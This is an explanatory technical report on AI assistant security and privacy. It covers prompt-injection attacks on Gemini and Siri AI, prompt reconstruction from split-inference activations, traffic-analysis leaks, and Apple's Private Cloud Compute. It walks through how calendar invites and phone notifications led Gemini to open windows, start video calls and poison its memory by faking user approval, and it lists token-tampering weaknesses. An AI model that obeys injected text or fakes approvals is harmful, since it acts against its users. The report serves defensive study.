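| Critical | Streaming video of the user; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing |
| High | Abusive messages; turning on the boiler; switching lights; locating the user |
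| Medium | Spam; deleting events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

The paper gives the share rated high or worse as 73%, although ten out of 14 is 71%. "Very likely" is also a misleading label, because the score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone tries it. The ratings are still good evidence that these attacks needed no special skill or equipment, which many people in the industry had doubted.

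### Google's fixes and the next attack

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five defences that June:

- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files
- reminders to the model to stick to the user's task
- removal of suspicious links
- user confirmation for risky actions
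- notices that tell users when a defence has blocked something

In a statement printed in the paper, Google said it had rerun the original attacks with many variations and confirmed that the defences worked, but it gave no success rates.

The paper contains no independent test of Google's fixes. Its often-quoted finding that defences reduce every risk to medium or lower is an estimate for a set of defences that the researchers proposed themselves. They assumed that an attacker facing these defences would need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge and months of preparation. These assumptions lower the likelihood score to 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six factors in the score would move the six most serious scenarios from medium back to high.

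Yair, of the security company SafeBreach, later tested Google's defences. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), the old trick of waiting for the user to say "thanks" now failed every time. Yair switched from invitations to phone notifications, which Gemini can read aloud on Android. Anyone who can send the user a text or a WhatsApp message can put words into a notification.

By trial and error, Yair found that Gemini would still act on a simple "yes" if its own previous message had asked for permission. The new attack therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a form the user would not notice or understand, next to a harmless question. When the user answered the harmless question, the window opened. The same method started a Zoom video call, which the fixes were supposed to prevent. It also planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a task to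 read the user's messages every evening. Because that memory is tied to the Google account, a notification on a phone could affect what Gemini does on the same person's laptop.

Yair reported this in August 2025, two months after Google described its defences, and Google confirmed in November that an improved classifier stopped it. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. Google's defences were not identical to those in the paper's estimate, but the result suggests that the estimate was too optimistic. Yair's method relied on cleverly worded messages and apparently did not use a graphics cluster.

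### Why the model can't enforce the boundary

Google could keep adding defences around the model, but the model itself receives a meeting title in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. At each step, it calculates the probability of every possible next token from all the tokens before it:

P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n)

The formula does not record who wrote each token. A database program, by contrast, can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so it stores the name as a name even if it looks like a command.

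Developers can label outside text as untrusted by putting markers around it, a method called spotlighting. Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, recommends this method but warns that an attacker may be able to word an injection so that it cancels the label. The markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they enclose, so training can teach a model to ignore instructions between them most of the time but can't guarantee that it will. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison made a similar objection to security guidance that told developers to clearly separate trusted instructions from outside content within the prompt. Willison considers it impossible to do this unambiguously.

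Users also sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in outside text, as in "Read Anna's email and do what she asks." A model that ignored every instruction in an email would be safer, but it could not carry out this request. Whether a sentence in the email counts as a command depends on what the user wanted, and the model has to infer that from a single stream of text containing both the request and the email.

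Google now describes indirect prompt injection as a problem it will have to keep working on. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes a permanent cycle in which Google collects new attacks, generates variations and retrains its defences. Gavish reports that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful without slowing its routine work, but gives no figures for either.

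### Siri AI and the walls between apps

Phones normally keep apps from reading each other's data. An assistant that works across apps is an approved exception, so text that arrives in one app can influence what happens in another.

Apple's Siri AI, which came with iOS 27 in September 2026, is built to do this. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Siri planned a party for a World Cup match. Siri got the schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, wrote an invitation with the recipe and prepared to send it to a group chat.

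In the 2025 attacks, Gemini could use only the tools Google had given it, though one of them could open other apps. With Siri, app developers can add their own actions. Antipov (2026), in *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать*, reported in November that Apple had opened Siri AI to all developers, which will let people do by voice what used to require opening an app, though ordinary users have to wait. Each new app adds to the possible combinations of outside text and harmful actions. If ten apps bring in outside text and 20 actions can do damage, there are 200 such pairs, and an eleventh source adds another 20.

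Running the model on the phone doesn't solve this, because the malicious text still reaches the phone. Fox News reported that researchers at RSAC had used prompt injection and unusual text characters to manipulate Apple's on-device model in 76 of 100 tests. Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4, before Siri AI came out, so we can't infer from this figure how well the new assistant would resist such attacks.

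Siri's access to personal data also raises privacy questions when there is no attack. The friend who mentioned cookies in a private message did not agree to let an assistant search it and use it in an invitation to a whole group. The user may not notice how much Siri can access, either. According to *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), turning on Siri AI merges it with Spotlight, the phone's search function, so someone who only wants to find an app now also invokes Siri. Users can restrict Siri's access one app at a time with the "Learn from this App" switch in the Siri settings, according to *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever* (Adorno, 2026). Such switches are too coarse for a user who is happy for Siri to read messages and send invitations, but not to put the contents of one into the other.

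### Confirmations and filters

The most obvious defence is to ask the user before doing anything risky. Apple's system rates the risk of each action just before it runs. Part of the rating is fixed (deleting photos always counts as destructive), and part depends on the current state of the system. If the risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm and blocks the action if they refuse.

Apple's talk uses a kitchen timer to show why the fixed part is not enough. Setting a timer seems harmless, but a timer can have a label written by the model, and an attacker could get the model to put an instruction there. When the user later asks Siri to list the timers, the instruction enters a new conversation. Siri may therefore need to ask about a timer in some situations but not others.

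Confirmation works only if the user sees what they are approving. Yair's attack succeeded because the request for permission was part of Gemini's output, which the attacker had already influenced. If the phone instead displayed a fixed dialog naming the action in the user's language, the action would be much harder to disguise. But a driver can't safely read a dialog. The assistant could refuse to open windows by voice, though hands-free control is a large part of its appeal.

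Confirmations also demand the user's attention. An assistant that asks before switching on every lamp is slower than the light switch, and people who see the same question ten times a day will probably stop reading it. Neither Google nor Apple gives figures on how often users approve a request without reading it, so it is hard to know how much protection a confirmation adds.

Classifiers avoid this burden by removing malicious text before the model acts on it. Their weakness is that attackers can keep trying. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of malicious messages and an attacker sends 100 different ones. If each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one gets through is

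1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attackers can do better than chance by learning from each failure. In tests of Gemini 2.0 reported by SecurityWeek, such adaptive attacks raised the success rate against its defences in 16 of 24 cases. Google used the results to train Gemini 2.5. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that criminals are also targeting AI assistants. In October 2026, it says, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate these assistants as well as human readers.

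A stricter classifier lets fewer attacks through but blocks more legitimate text. Google's classifier can drop one suspicious email from an answer or block the whole answer, so a summary might omit a security newsletter that quotes an attack as a warning. Google does not publish how often such mistakes happen.

### Keeping outside text away from the controls

A more thorough approach separates the part of the assistant that reads untrusted text from the part that acts. A model with no tools reads the invitation, and a second model uses the tools without ever receiving the invitation's text. If the user asks for tomorrow's meetings, the reading model extracts the titles and times, and ordinary software displays them. The acting model receives only the number of events.

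Gemini already had a partial version of this separation in 2025, since its calendar agent worked in private. It failed because the agent passed its answer to the orchestrator as free text that still contained the attacker's instruction. For the separation to hold, the reading model must pass on only restricted values, such as a date, or references to text that the acting model cannot open.

Even then, the attacker keeps some influence. Apple's talk distinguishes action poisoning, in which an attacker changes which action the assistant takes, from data poisoning, in which the attacker changes the details of the action. Strict separation stops an email from turning a request for a summary into a command to open a window, but it may not stop a false address in that email from ending up in a message the user asked to send. It also makes the assistant much less useful, because the assistant can't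 "do what Anna asks" if the acting model has no access to what Anna asked.

Nassi and colleagues propose some less drastic rules. After the assistant has read outside text, it would need the user's approval to start another agent, and it could not save anything to long-term memory. They also suggest planning each request twice, once with the outside text and once without it. If only the plan made with the calendar includes opening a window, the assistant asks the user. This takes extra computation and would flag legitimate requests, such as "Turn on the heating an hour before my first meeting," where the calendar is supposed to affect the result.

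Yair's tests give some evidence on rules of this kind. Google had blocked both delayed instructions and chains of tool calls that start from outside text, and the original attack never worked again. But Google exempted actions the user had approved, and Yair bypassed the block by faking the approval.

Another option is to limit which kinds of access an assistant can have at the same time. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the assistant from sending private data to a stranger. An inbox supplies the first two, since it is private and anyone can write to it, so the usual choice is to limit outgoing communication. AISeal's outbound controls do this on the phone.

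Google restricts the links that Gemini can open. Yair found that Gemini opened only addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service listed as safe, and apparently not those with extra data attached, like the one that had carried the six meeting titles. However, Gemini would open an approved address that redirected the phone to a Zoom call.

Blocking communication would not have protected the boiler, because turning it on requires no private data and sends nothing to the attacker. Apple therefore widens the last part of the trifecta to include any action with side effects. Applied strictly, that rule would also forbid the World Cup party, which combined a web page, private messages and an outgoing invitation.

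Users can cut off one source of outside text themselves. EFF, a digital rights group, explains how to revoke the Google app's access to notifications. Doing so would have blocked the route Yair used, but it also stops Gemini from reading incoming messages aloud to someone who is driving.

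## Splitting a model between device and server

Confirmations and filters protect an assistant from outsiders, but the company that runs the model can still read any text that reaches its servers. In split inference, the user's device runs the model's first layers and sends the server only the resulting activations, to avoid sending the text itself. Researchers have shown that the company can often reconstruct the prompt from these activations.

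### From a prompt to an 800 KB message

Each layer of a language model takes in a block of numbers and passes a new block to the next layer. If the device has the first k layers, the two computers produce an answer like this:

1. The device divides the prompt into tokens and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
2. The device runs these lists through its k layers. The result is a block of activations with one row per token and D numbers in each row, where D is the model's hidden size.
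3. The device sends the block to the server.
4. The server runs the remaining layers, chooses the next token of the answer and sends it back.
5. The device runs the new token through its own layers and sends one more row. The server has kept its results for the earlier tokens, so the device doesn't send them again. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the answer is complete.

In Mistral 7B, an openly published model with 32 layers, D is 4,096, and each number usually takes 2 bytes. The message for a 100-token prompt is therefore

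100 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes, or about 800 KB.

The same prompt would take about 450 bytes as text, so the message is about 1,800 times larger. Sending it takes about two thirds of a second at an upload speed of 10 megabits per second. Each later token adds only 8 KB.

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) describes the appeal of this arrangement: the phone does little work, the publisher keeps most of its weights secret, and the user's words stay on the phone. But in this basic version, the server chooses every token of the answer, so its operator can read all of it. An answer that begins "Chemotherapy often causes" reveals a lot about the question.

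### Searching for the prompt that fits

Anyone who knows the device's layers can search for a prompt that would produce the same activations the device sends, even though no text leaves the device.

Suppose a toy model has a three-word vocabulary, and each word has an embedding of two numbers: "rent" is (1, 0), "debt" is (1, 1) and "cat" is (0, 1). The device's only layer turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a − b). The user types "debt", so the server receives (3, 0). Its operator starts with a random guess, such as (0.5, 0.2), which the layer turns into (1.2, 0.3). The operator keeps adjusting the guess to bring the result closer to (3, 0). When the guess reaches (0.98, 1.03), the result is (2.99, −0.05), and the word with the embedding nearest the guess is "debt".

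With only three words, the operator could simply have tried them all. A real model may know 150,000 tokens, which makes 150,000¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Adjusting the numbers avoids this problem, because calculus shows which small change to the guess will reduce the mismatch. In May 2026 Fan and Wang published an attack of this kind called ActInv, which solves

E* = arg min_E Dist(F(E), H)

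- H is the block of activations that the server received.
- F is the part of the model that runs on the device.
- E is the attacker's guess, a block of embeddings with one row per token.
- Dist measures how different two blocks are. ActInv uses cosine distance, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths.
- arg min_E means the value of E that makes this distance smallest, and E* is that value.

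ActInv then replaces each row of E* with the token whose embedding is nearest. Fan and Wang also cite a 2025 proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so in principle only the right prompt can produce a perfect match.

The weakness also affects images. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, used the same kind of search to reconstruct them, adding a penalty for unrealistic pictures to the minimization.

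### What ActInv recovered

Fan and Wang assume an honest-but-curious server, whose operator runs the model correctly but tries to read the prompts. They also assume the operator knows all the weights, which is realistic when the same company supplies the device's layers. They tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion weights and four Falcon3 models with 1 to 10 billion, running the first five layers of each on the device. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general questions, and iCliniq, a collection of patient-doctor conversations.

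The ActInv attack recovered 98.5% to 99.9% of prompt tokens with the Qwen3 models and 92.1% to 99.1% with the Falcon3 models. The larger Falcon3 models leaked more than the smaller ones. Some earlier attacks were about as accurate, but they needed an extra language model or recovered the prompt one token at a time. On shortened prompts, ActInv took 0.78 minutes, while the token-by-token attack took 4.92 minutes.

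The attack also requires little computing. Fan and Wang estimate 40 seconds for a 100-token prompt on one desktop graphics card. They report a longer time, 7.2 minutes per prompt on Qwen3-8B, in their comparison with other attacks, but even that would not deter someone interested in a particular patient.

### Noise, zeros and more local layers

The device can add random noise to the activations before sending them. On Qwen3-0.6B, ActInv still recovered 86.8% of the AlpacaEval tokens at the second-highest noise level that Fan and Wang tried. Ten times as much noise cut this to 2.9%, but the average grade GPT-4o gave the answers also fell, from 2.64 to 0.54 out of 4.

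Keeping more layers on the device helps somewhat. Fan and Wang measured this with half of the activations set to zero, because the attack on unaltered activations was too accurate to show much difference. ActInv recovered 98.9% of the tokens when the device ran two layers, 85.5% with five and 69.8% with seven. A reader could still understand most prompts with 30% of the tokens missing, and each extra layer uses more of the device's memory.

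To find out why noise works so badly, Fan and Wang measured how errors grow when someone works backwards through a layer. If a layer multiplies its input by 10, an error of 0.1 in the output becomes an error of 0.01 in the recovered input. If it divides by 10, the same error becomes 1. Their Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF) measures this growth, and layers with a higher PAF are harder to reverse. Within Falcon3-1B, the PAF ranged from 0.116 to 5.281.

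The steps that make a model nonlinear had low PAFs in all four models examined. This is surprising because people often assume that nonlinearity makes a model hard to reverse. Removing those steps made the model produce only meaningless characters.

However, their check of the measure is hard to interpret. They expected skipping a layer with a high PAF to help the attack, but they report negative correlations, which suggest the opposite.

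The measure led to a better defence, PriPert. Like simple sparsification, which removes the smallest activations, PriPert sets some activations to zero, but it uses the device's layers to calculate which zeros would cause the largest error for someone trying to reconstruct the input. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B on AlpacaEval. The grade is GPT-4o's average score for accuracy and completeness, out of 4.

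| Activations set to zero | Simple: tokens recovered | Simple: grade | PriPert: tokens recovered | PriPert: grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0% | 3.51 | 85.9% | 3.75 |
| 30% | 98.4% | 2.73 | 67.6% | 3.33 |
| 50% | 95.9% | 1.95 | 41.0% | 2.73 |
| 70% | 76.3% | 1.78 | 20.6% | 2.46 |
| 90% | 37.2% | 1.47 | 14.0% | 2.17 |

The fairest comparison is between PriPert at 50% and simple sparsification at 30%, because their answers are equally good, with both scoring 2.73. ActInv recovers 41.0% of the tokens under PriPert and 98.4% under sparsification. PriPert is clearly better, but this level of privacy makes the answers noticeably worse. PriPert also took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful desktop graphics card, compared with about 1 second for the simpler defences, and would be slower on a phone.

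An attacker who knows about PriPert might do better than these figures by comparing only the positions that were not zeroed. Fan and Wang argue that ActInv is already adapted to PriPert because cosine distance ignores positions where the received activations are zero. But the formula also divides by the overall size of the guess's activations, including those at the zeroed positions, so the zeros still distort the search. Zeroing half of 4,096 activations leaves 2,048 numbers per token, and choosing one token out of 150,000 takes only about 17 bits of information.

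### Two designs that keep more on the device

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) proposes a design for ordinary internet connections, where each message takes a while to arrive. The device keeps the model's first and last layers, so the cloud receives neither the prompt nor the answer as text. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on giving the device control over the conversation history that the cloud stores. Both designs assume an honest-but-curious cloud operator.

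| | Cunningham | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the device runs | Embeddings, the first two and last two layers, and the choice of each token | Embeddings, a small part of the final calculation, and the choice of each token |
| What the cloud operator must not know | The weights of the device's layers | The weights of the device's small private modules |
| Network round trip | About 80 ms | 20 ms |
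| Speed with a 7-billion-weight model | 8.3 tokens per second, or 9.3 with speculative decoding | 10.4 tokens per second on a device with a graphics card, 6.1 to 6.6 on weaker ones |
| What the cloud still receives | Activations two layers away from the prompt and from the answer | Embeddings of the prompt, the tokens of the answer, and the stored history |
| Test of an inversion attack | A simple attack recovered 59% of tokens | None |

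Both use speculative decoding to reduce waiting. Normally, every token of the answer needs its own round trip to the cloud. Cunningham measured 120 ms per token, including 77 ms for the network. With speculative decoding, the device guesses several tokens ahead, and the cloud checks all the guesses in one round trip. If the device guesses "the end of the" where the full model would write "the end of a", the device keeps the first three words and takes "a" from the model, so one trip produces four words.

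Cunningham's version takes its guesses from short sequences in earlier steps. On average, each trip between device and server produced only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens. Code was generated 27% faster because it is repetitive, but creative writing was no faster because checking the wrong guesses used up the time saved. Li and colleagues put a small guessing module on the device, which cut the time per token from 126 to 96 ms.

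The speeds in the table are hard to compare because the networks differ. Cunningham's formula predicts 15.9 tokens per second on a 20 ms connection, even without speculative decoding. Li and colleagues report that their design takes 46% less time per token than a basic split and less than half as long as running everything in the cloud. But their cloud-only version took 239 ms per token, which is suspiciously slow given that Cunningham's cloud server ran 28 of Mistral's 32 layers in 16 ms.

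Cunningham's test didn't require splitting the model, because the device's graphics card could run all of Mistral 7B by itself at about 39 tokens per second. Splitting makes more sense for a model that doesn't fit on the device. Cunningham estimates that a split model with 70 billion weights would run at 8 to 9 tokens per second.

Cunningham's privacy claim depends on keeping the device's layers secret. Mistral publishes its weights, so each user or company would have to retrain those layers privately. To estimate the remaining leakage, Cunningham trained a small network on about 880 examples to guess tokens from their activations. It identified 59% of the tokens when the device ran the first two layers and 35% when it ran eight. These figures varied by about 10 points between runs. Cunningham regards them as a minimum for the leakage, because the network guessed each token without using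 the rest of the sentence.

Private retraining is weak protection. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, tested models whose owners had retrained the first and last layers on private data, so the attacker knew only the original public versions of those layers. Retraining usually changes a model only slightly, so the public layers remain a good approximation. Feeding the cloud's final activations into the public last layers gave a rough copy of the answer, and a small model trained on 50 examples gave a rough copy of the prompt. The attack then refined both with a search like ActInv's, working on 50 tokens at a time.

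The reconstructions scored between 0.80 and 0.985 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text where 1 is a perfect match. Gu and colleagues' own defence, ADMI, trains the device's layers to differ greatly from the public version and to pass on less information about the prompt. It cut the score to below 0.08 in eight of nine tests and to 0.27 in the ninth. The quality of the answers dropped noticeably in some tests and improved in others. ADMI also needs special training for each model and adds computation to every request.

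Li and colleagues' design has a more basic weakness, because the device sends embeddings before running any layers. An operator who has the model's embedding table can recover each token with little searching, by subtracting the standard values that mark the token's position and type and then looking up the nearest entry. The company that runs the rest of the model would normally have this table. The device also sends each chosen token back to the cloud for checking, which reveals the answer directly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that activations can leak information and make no formal privacy guarantee, but they did not test any attack.

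The device controls the use of conversation history through two values it sends with each request: a flag that allows or forbids the use of stored results from earlier in the conversation, and a limit on how many of those results the cloud may use. Someone who has discussed an illness and now wants a recipe could set the flag to forbid their use, with almost no loss of speed. This keeps the illness from influencing the recipe if the operator obeys the flag. But the cloud still holds the stored results, and nothing in the design prevents a curious operator from examining them.

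For high-risk uses, Li and colleagues recommend adding enclaves. With enclaves, the device could also send the whole request to an attested server, as Apple's devices do with Private Cloud Compute, instead of relying on activations being hard to read.

### Whisper Leak: topics from packet sizes

Encryption keeps both text and activations from an internet provider or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network. Such an eavesdropper can still record when each packet passes and how large it is. The usual encryption adds a constant amount to each message:

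encrypted size = original size + constant

If a service sends its answer one word at a time, the packet for "laundering" is nine bytes larger than the packet for "a". Attacks that reconstruct an assistant's replies need these individual lengths. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried only to identify the topic. This is also possible when a service sends several tokens together.

McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

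Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A score of 100% means perfect separation. In the results table, the best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models, although the text gives the number as 17. Scores were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models, and the lowest was 71%, for a model from Amazon.

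Real eavesdroppers would face a harder problem because few people ask about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the results for one such conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the conversations on the topic with 100% precision. Microsoft calls this a practical threat in its announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), but cautions that the figures are projections.

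That caution matters, because the 100% means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in a fairly small test. Suppose the test included a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,343. One false alarm among them would correspond to 4.3 in 10,000. A classifier that catches half of the target conversations would then have a precision of

0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3) ≈ 10%.

The paper reports almost exactly this figure, 10.5%, for several models at that level of recall. One mistake can therefore turn a perfect result into one in which nine out of ten flagged people asked about something else. But the attack improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper who watches someone for months can look for repeated matches.

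Later work suggests that packets reveal more than the topic. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own server. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and distinguished between six types of request with 76.7% accuracy. It also recognized which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy. These are laboratory results, and each type of request had only ten different prompts, so accuracy on new requests could be lower.

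### How providers responded

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and collected all their main results before any fixes. OpenAI and xAI responded in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" to each piece of a reply, filled with random text of varying length. Microsoft copied this for the models it hosts, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Some other providers declined to change anything or never replied.

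Adding random text hides the length of individual tokens but not the timing of the packets, and over a long answer the random lengths partly average out. It lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers. Sending tokens in groups of five worked well for most models, but for GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's servers it lowered the score only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets lowered the score by a similar amount and doubled or tripled the traffic.

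Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk practical. The projections partly support this. For a model with a score of about 93%, the classifier's precision was only 2.3% when it caught a tenth of the target conversations, which is too low to accuse anyone. But a government that only wanted a list of people to watch would have narrowed its search from one conversation in 10,000 to about one in 43.

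Users can avoid most of the leak by turning off streaming, but then they have to wait until the whole answer is ready. Microsoft also suggests using a VPN, which keeps the local network from seeing which service the user is contacting, though the VPN's operator can still see the packets.

Split inference changes what an eavesdropper can learn. In Cunningham's design, each token's activations take 8 KB, so packet sizes no longer reveal the length of each word. But the first message reveals the length of the prompt, since 800 KB means 100 tokens. Li and colleagues' design can also reveal the user's language, because the cloud saves bandwidth by returning scores only for tokens in that language. The scores take about 48 KB per token for English and 62 KB for Chinese.

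## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Unlike split inference, which tries to hide a prompt from the server that answers it, PCC has the device send the complete text to a server that decrypts it. Apple designed the server so that nobody else, including Apple's staff, can read the text. Google and Meta have since built similar services.

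Apple encrypts iMessages end to end, so it can carry them without being able to read them. This wouldn't work for a language model, which has to compute on the actual words. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the original description of the design, gives examples of how an ordinary cloud service can leak those words by accident. A new version of the software might start logging prompts, or an engineer backing up a server during an outage might copy users' data, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

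### The five requirements

Stateless computation means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards. The program that runs the model deletes the data once it has replied, and the server regularly replaces the areas of memory that held it, in case anything remains. The server also encrypts its data disk with a random key that it generates at every restart and never saves, so data from before the restart becomes unreadable. The key comes from the Secure Enclave, a small separate processor in Apple's chips that protects keys and doesn't run the model.

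Apple also wanted enforceable guarantees, meaning the technology has to ensure that the promises hold even when people make mistakes. A cloud service has many parts that are hard to analyse, such as the load balancers that distribute requests among servers. PCC's load balancers never get the keys to decrypt a request, so a mistake in one can't reveal the text. The servers can run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while a server is operating.

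Apple provides "no privileged runtime access" mostly by leaving administrative tools out of PCC servers. Administrators usually manage servers through a remote shell, a command line that lets them do almost anything. PCC servers have no remote shell, no debugging tools and no general-purpose log. They can send out only the kinds of measurements and log entries that Apple has specified in advance. These restrictions presumably make outages harder to fix.

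Non-targetability means that an attacker who wants one person's data has to attack the whole system, which takes more resources and is easier to detect. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) calls the idea new to machine learning. To protect the hardware, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks at the data centre. Requests also carry no outwardly visible information that would let an attacker steer a particular person's requests to a server the attacker controls.

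Verifiable transparency requires that outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the production servers run it. Apple records the measurements of every release in a transparency log, and its devices send data only to servers whose measurements match the log. Apple also publishes the software, but this can take up to 90 days after a release enters the log, so devices may rely on a release before outsiders can inspect it.

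### One request, from token to deletion

Apple pays for these servers and wants only eligible devices to use them. An ordinary login would do this, but it would also tell Apple who sent each request. PCC uses anonymous tokens instead. The device collects them in advance, so most requests start at step 3:

1. The device identifies itself to Apple's Identity Service, which checks that the account and device may use PCC. The service signs an eligibility token without seeing its final form.
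2. The device sends the eligibility token through an oblivious relay to a separate Token Granting Service. In return it gets a batch of one-time tokens, which the service has also signed without seeing.
3. When the user asks for a summary, the device requests a list of available servers. The load balancer picks a few that are likely to be ready, without knowing who is asking.
4. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for its measurements in the transparency log. It rejects any server that fails.
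5. The device encrypts the request, then encrypts the key to it separately for each server that passed. The eligibility token goes inside the encrypted part and a one-time token goes outside.
6. The relay forwards the request without the device's network address. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request to a server.
7. The server decrypts the request, checks the eligibility token, runs the model and returns the reply. It then deletes the data.

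The signatures in steps 1 and 2 are blind signatures, a method that lets someone sign a number without learning what it is. PCC uses a version based on RSA, a common encryption system. The signer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. To sign a number m, the signer calculates

signature = m^d mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives m again. Take n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the device has chosen 5 as its token.

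- The device picks a random mask, 2, and calculates 5 × 2³ = 40. The remainder after dividing by 33 is 7, so it sends 7 to Apple.
- Apple signs the 7. Since 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28, it returns 28.
- The device divides 28 by its mask and gets 14, a valid signature on 5. (Division with remainders usually takes an extra step, but here the ordinary kind works.)
- Later, the device presents 5 and 14. Apple calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature is genuine.

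Apple signed a 7 and later received a 5, but it can't link the two. A device with the token 4 and the mask 10 would also have sent a 7, because 4 × 10³ = 4,000 leaves the same remainder. Real tokens use numbers with hundreds of digits. *Private Access Tokens* (2021), an IETF draft standard for websites, uses the same kind of signature so that nobody can link the issuing of a token to its use.

| Party | What it receives | What the design keeps from it |
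|---|---|---|
| Apple's Identity Service | The account and device; a masked token | Every request |
| Relay, run by another company | The device's network address; encrypted data | The text |
| Token Granting Service | The eligibility token | The account and network address |
| Load balancer and gateway | The type of model needed; a one-time token | The account, network address and text |
| PCC server | The text; the eligibility token | The account and network address |
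| Apple's administrators | Measurements and log entries specified in advance | The text |

The rows are accurate only if the parties don't compare records and the text doesn't include its author's name. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* makes the first assumption for private AI services in general.

Sending each request to only a few servers limits what an attacker gains from taking over one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 servers and each request goes to five. An attacker with one server could then decrypt 0.5% of requests. Over 100 requests from the same person, the chance of catching at least one is

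1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The attacker would therefore see some people's requests but couldn't choose whose. These numbers are invented, since Apple gives neither figure in its description.

### What leaves the device

Apple publishes much of PCC's design, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the software on their own phones follows it. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered that software on a Mac and an iPhone and concluded that it uses the published protocol, with some deviations.

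They also tested which features of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI functions, used the cloud in macOS 15.4.

| Feature | Ran on the Mac | Used PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Tools | Proofreading; rewriting; changing the tone | Summaries; key points; lists; tables; the user's own instructions |
| Mail | Automatic preview summaries | The Summarize function; suggested replies |
| Images | Image and emoji generation; photo clean-up | None |

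Rewriting an email happens on the Mac, but turning it into a list uses PCC, which a user could hardly guess. A background program decides where each request goes without telling the user, and no setting restricts Apple Intelligence to local models. Someone who wants certain emails to stay on the Mac has to know which functions use PCC and avoid them. Owners can look up transparency data afterwards in a report kept on the device.

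In Dittmar and colleagues' own test, the automatic summaries ran locally, so their claim that turning on Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's email to PCC is overstated.

PCC has also taken on more work since then. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company documents, found on 7 July that the contents page of Apple's security guide had become much longer. According to ConductAtlas, the new topics include generating images, producing speech and describing recordings from home security cameras. The missing notice matters for camera recordings, for example, because a person who accepts that a server briefly processes an email may feel differently about video from their hallway.

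### Reused tokens and unchecked signatures

To test the checks in Apple's cloud, Dittmar and colleagues changed the tokens stored on a Mac and watched which requests still worked.

| What they changed | Result | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Used tokens from another Mac, alone or mixed with the Mac's own | PCC accepted them | Eligible devices can share access; nobody's text |
| Used expired one-time tokens | PCC refused them | Nothing |
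| Used the same one-time token again | It worked two to five times, then stopped | Some extra use of Apple's servers |
| Blanked the whole eligibility token | PCC refused it | Nothing |
| Blanked the eligibility token's signature and two other fields | PCC accepted it, if the one-time token was valid | A way around future bans on abusive devices |

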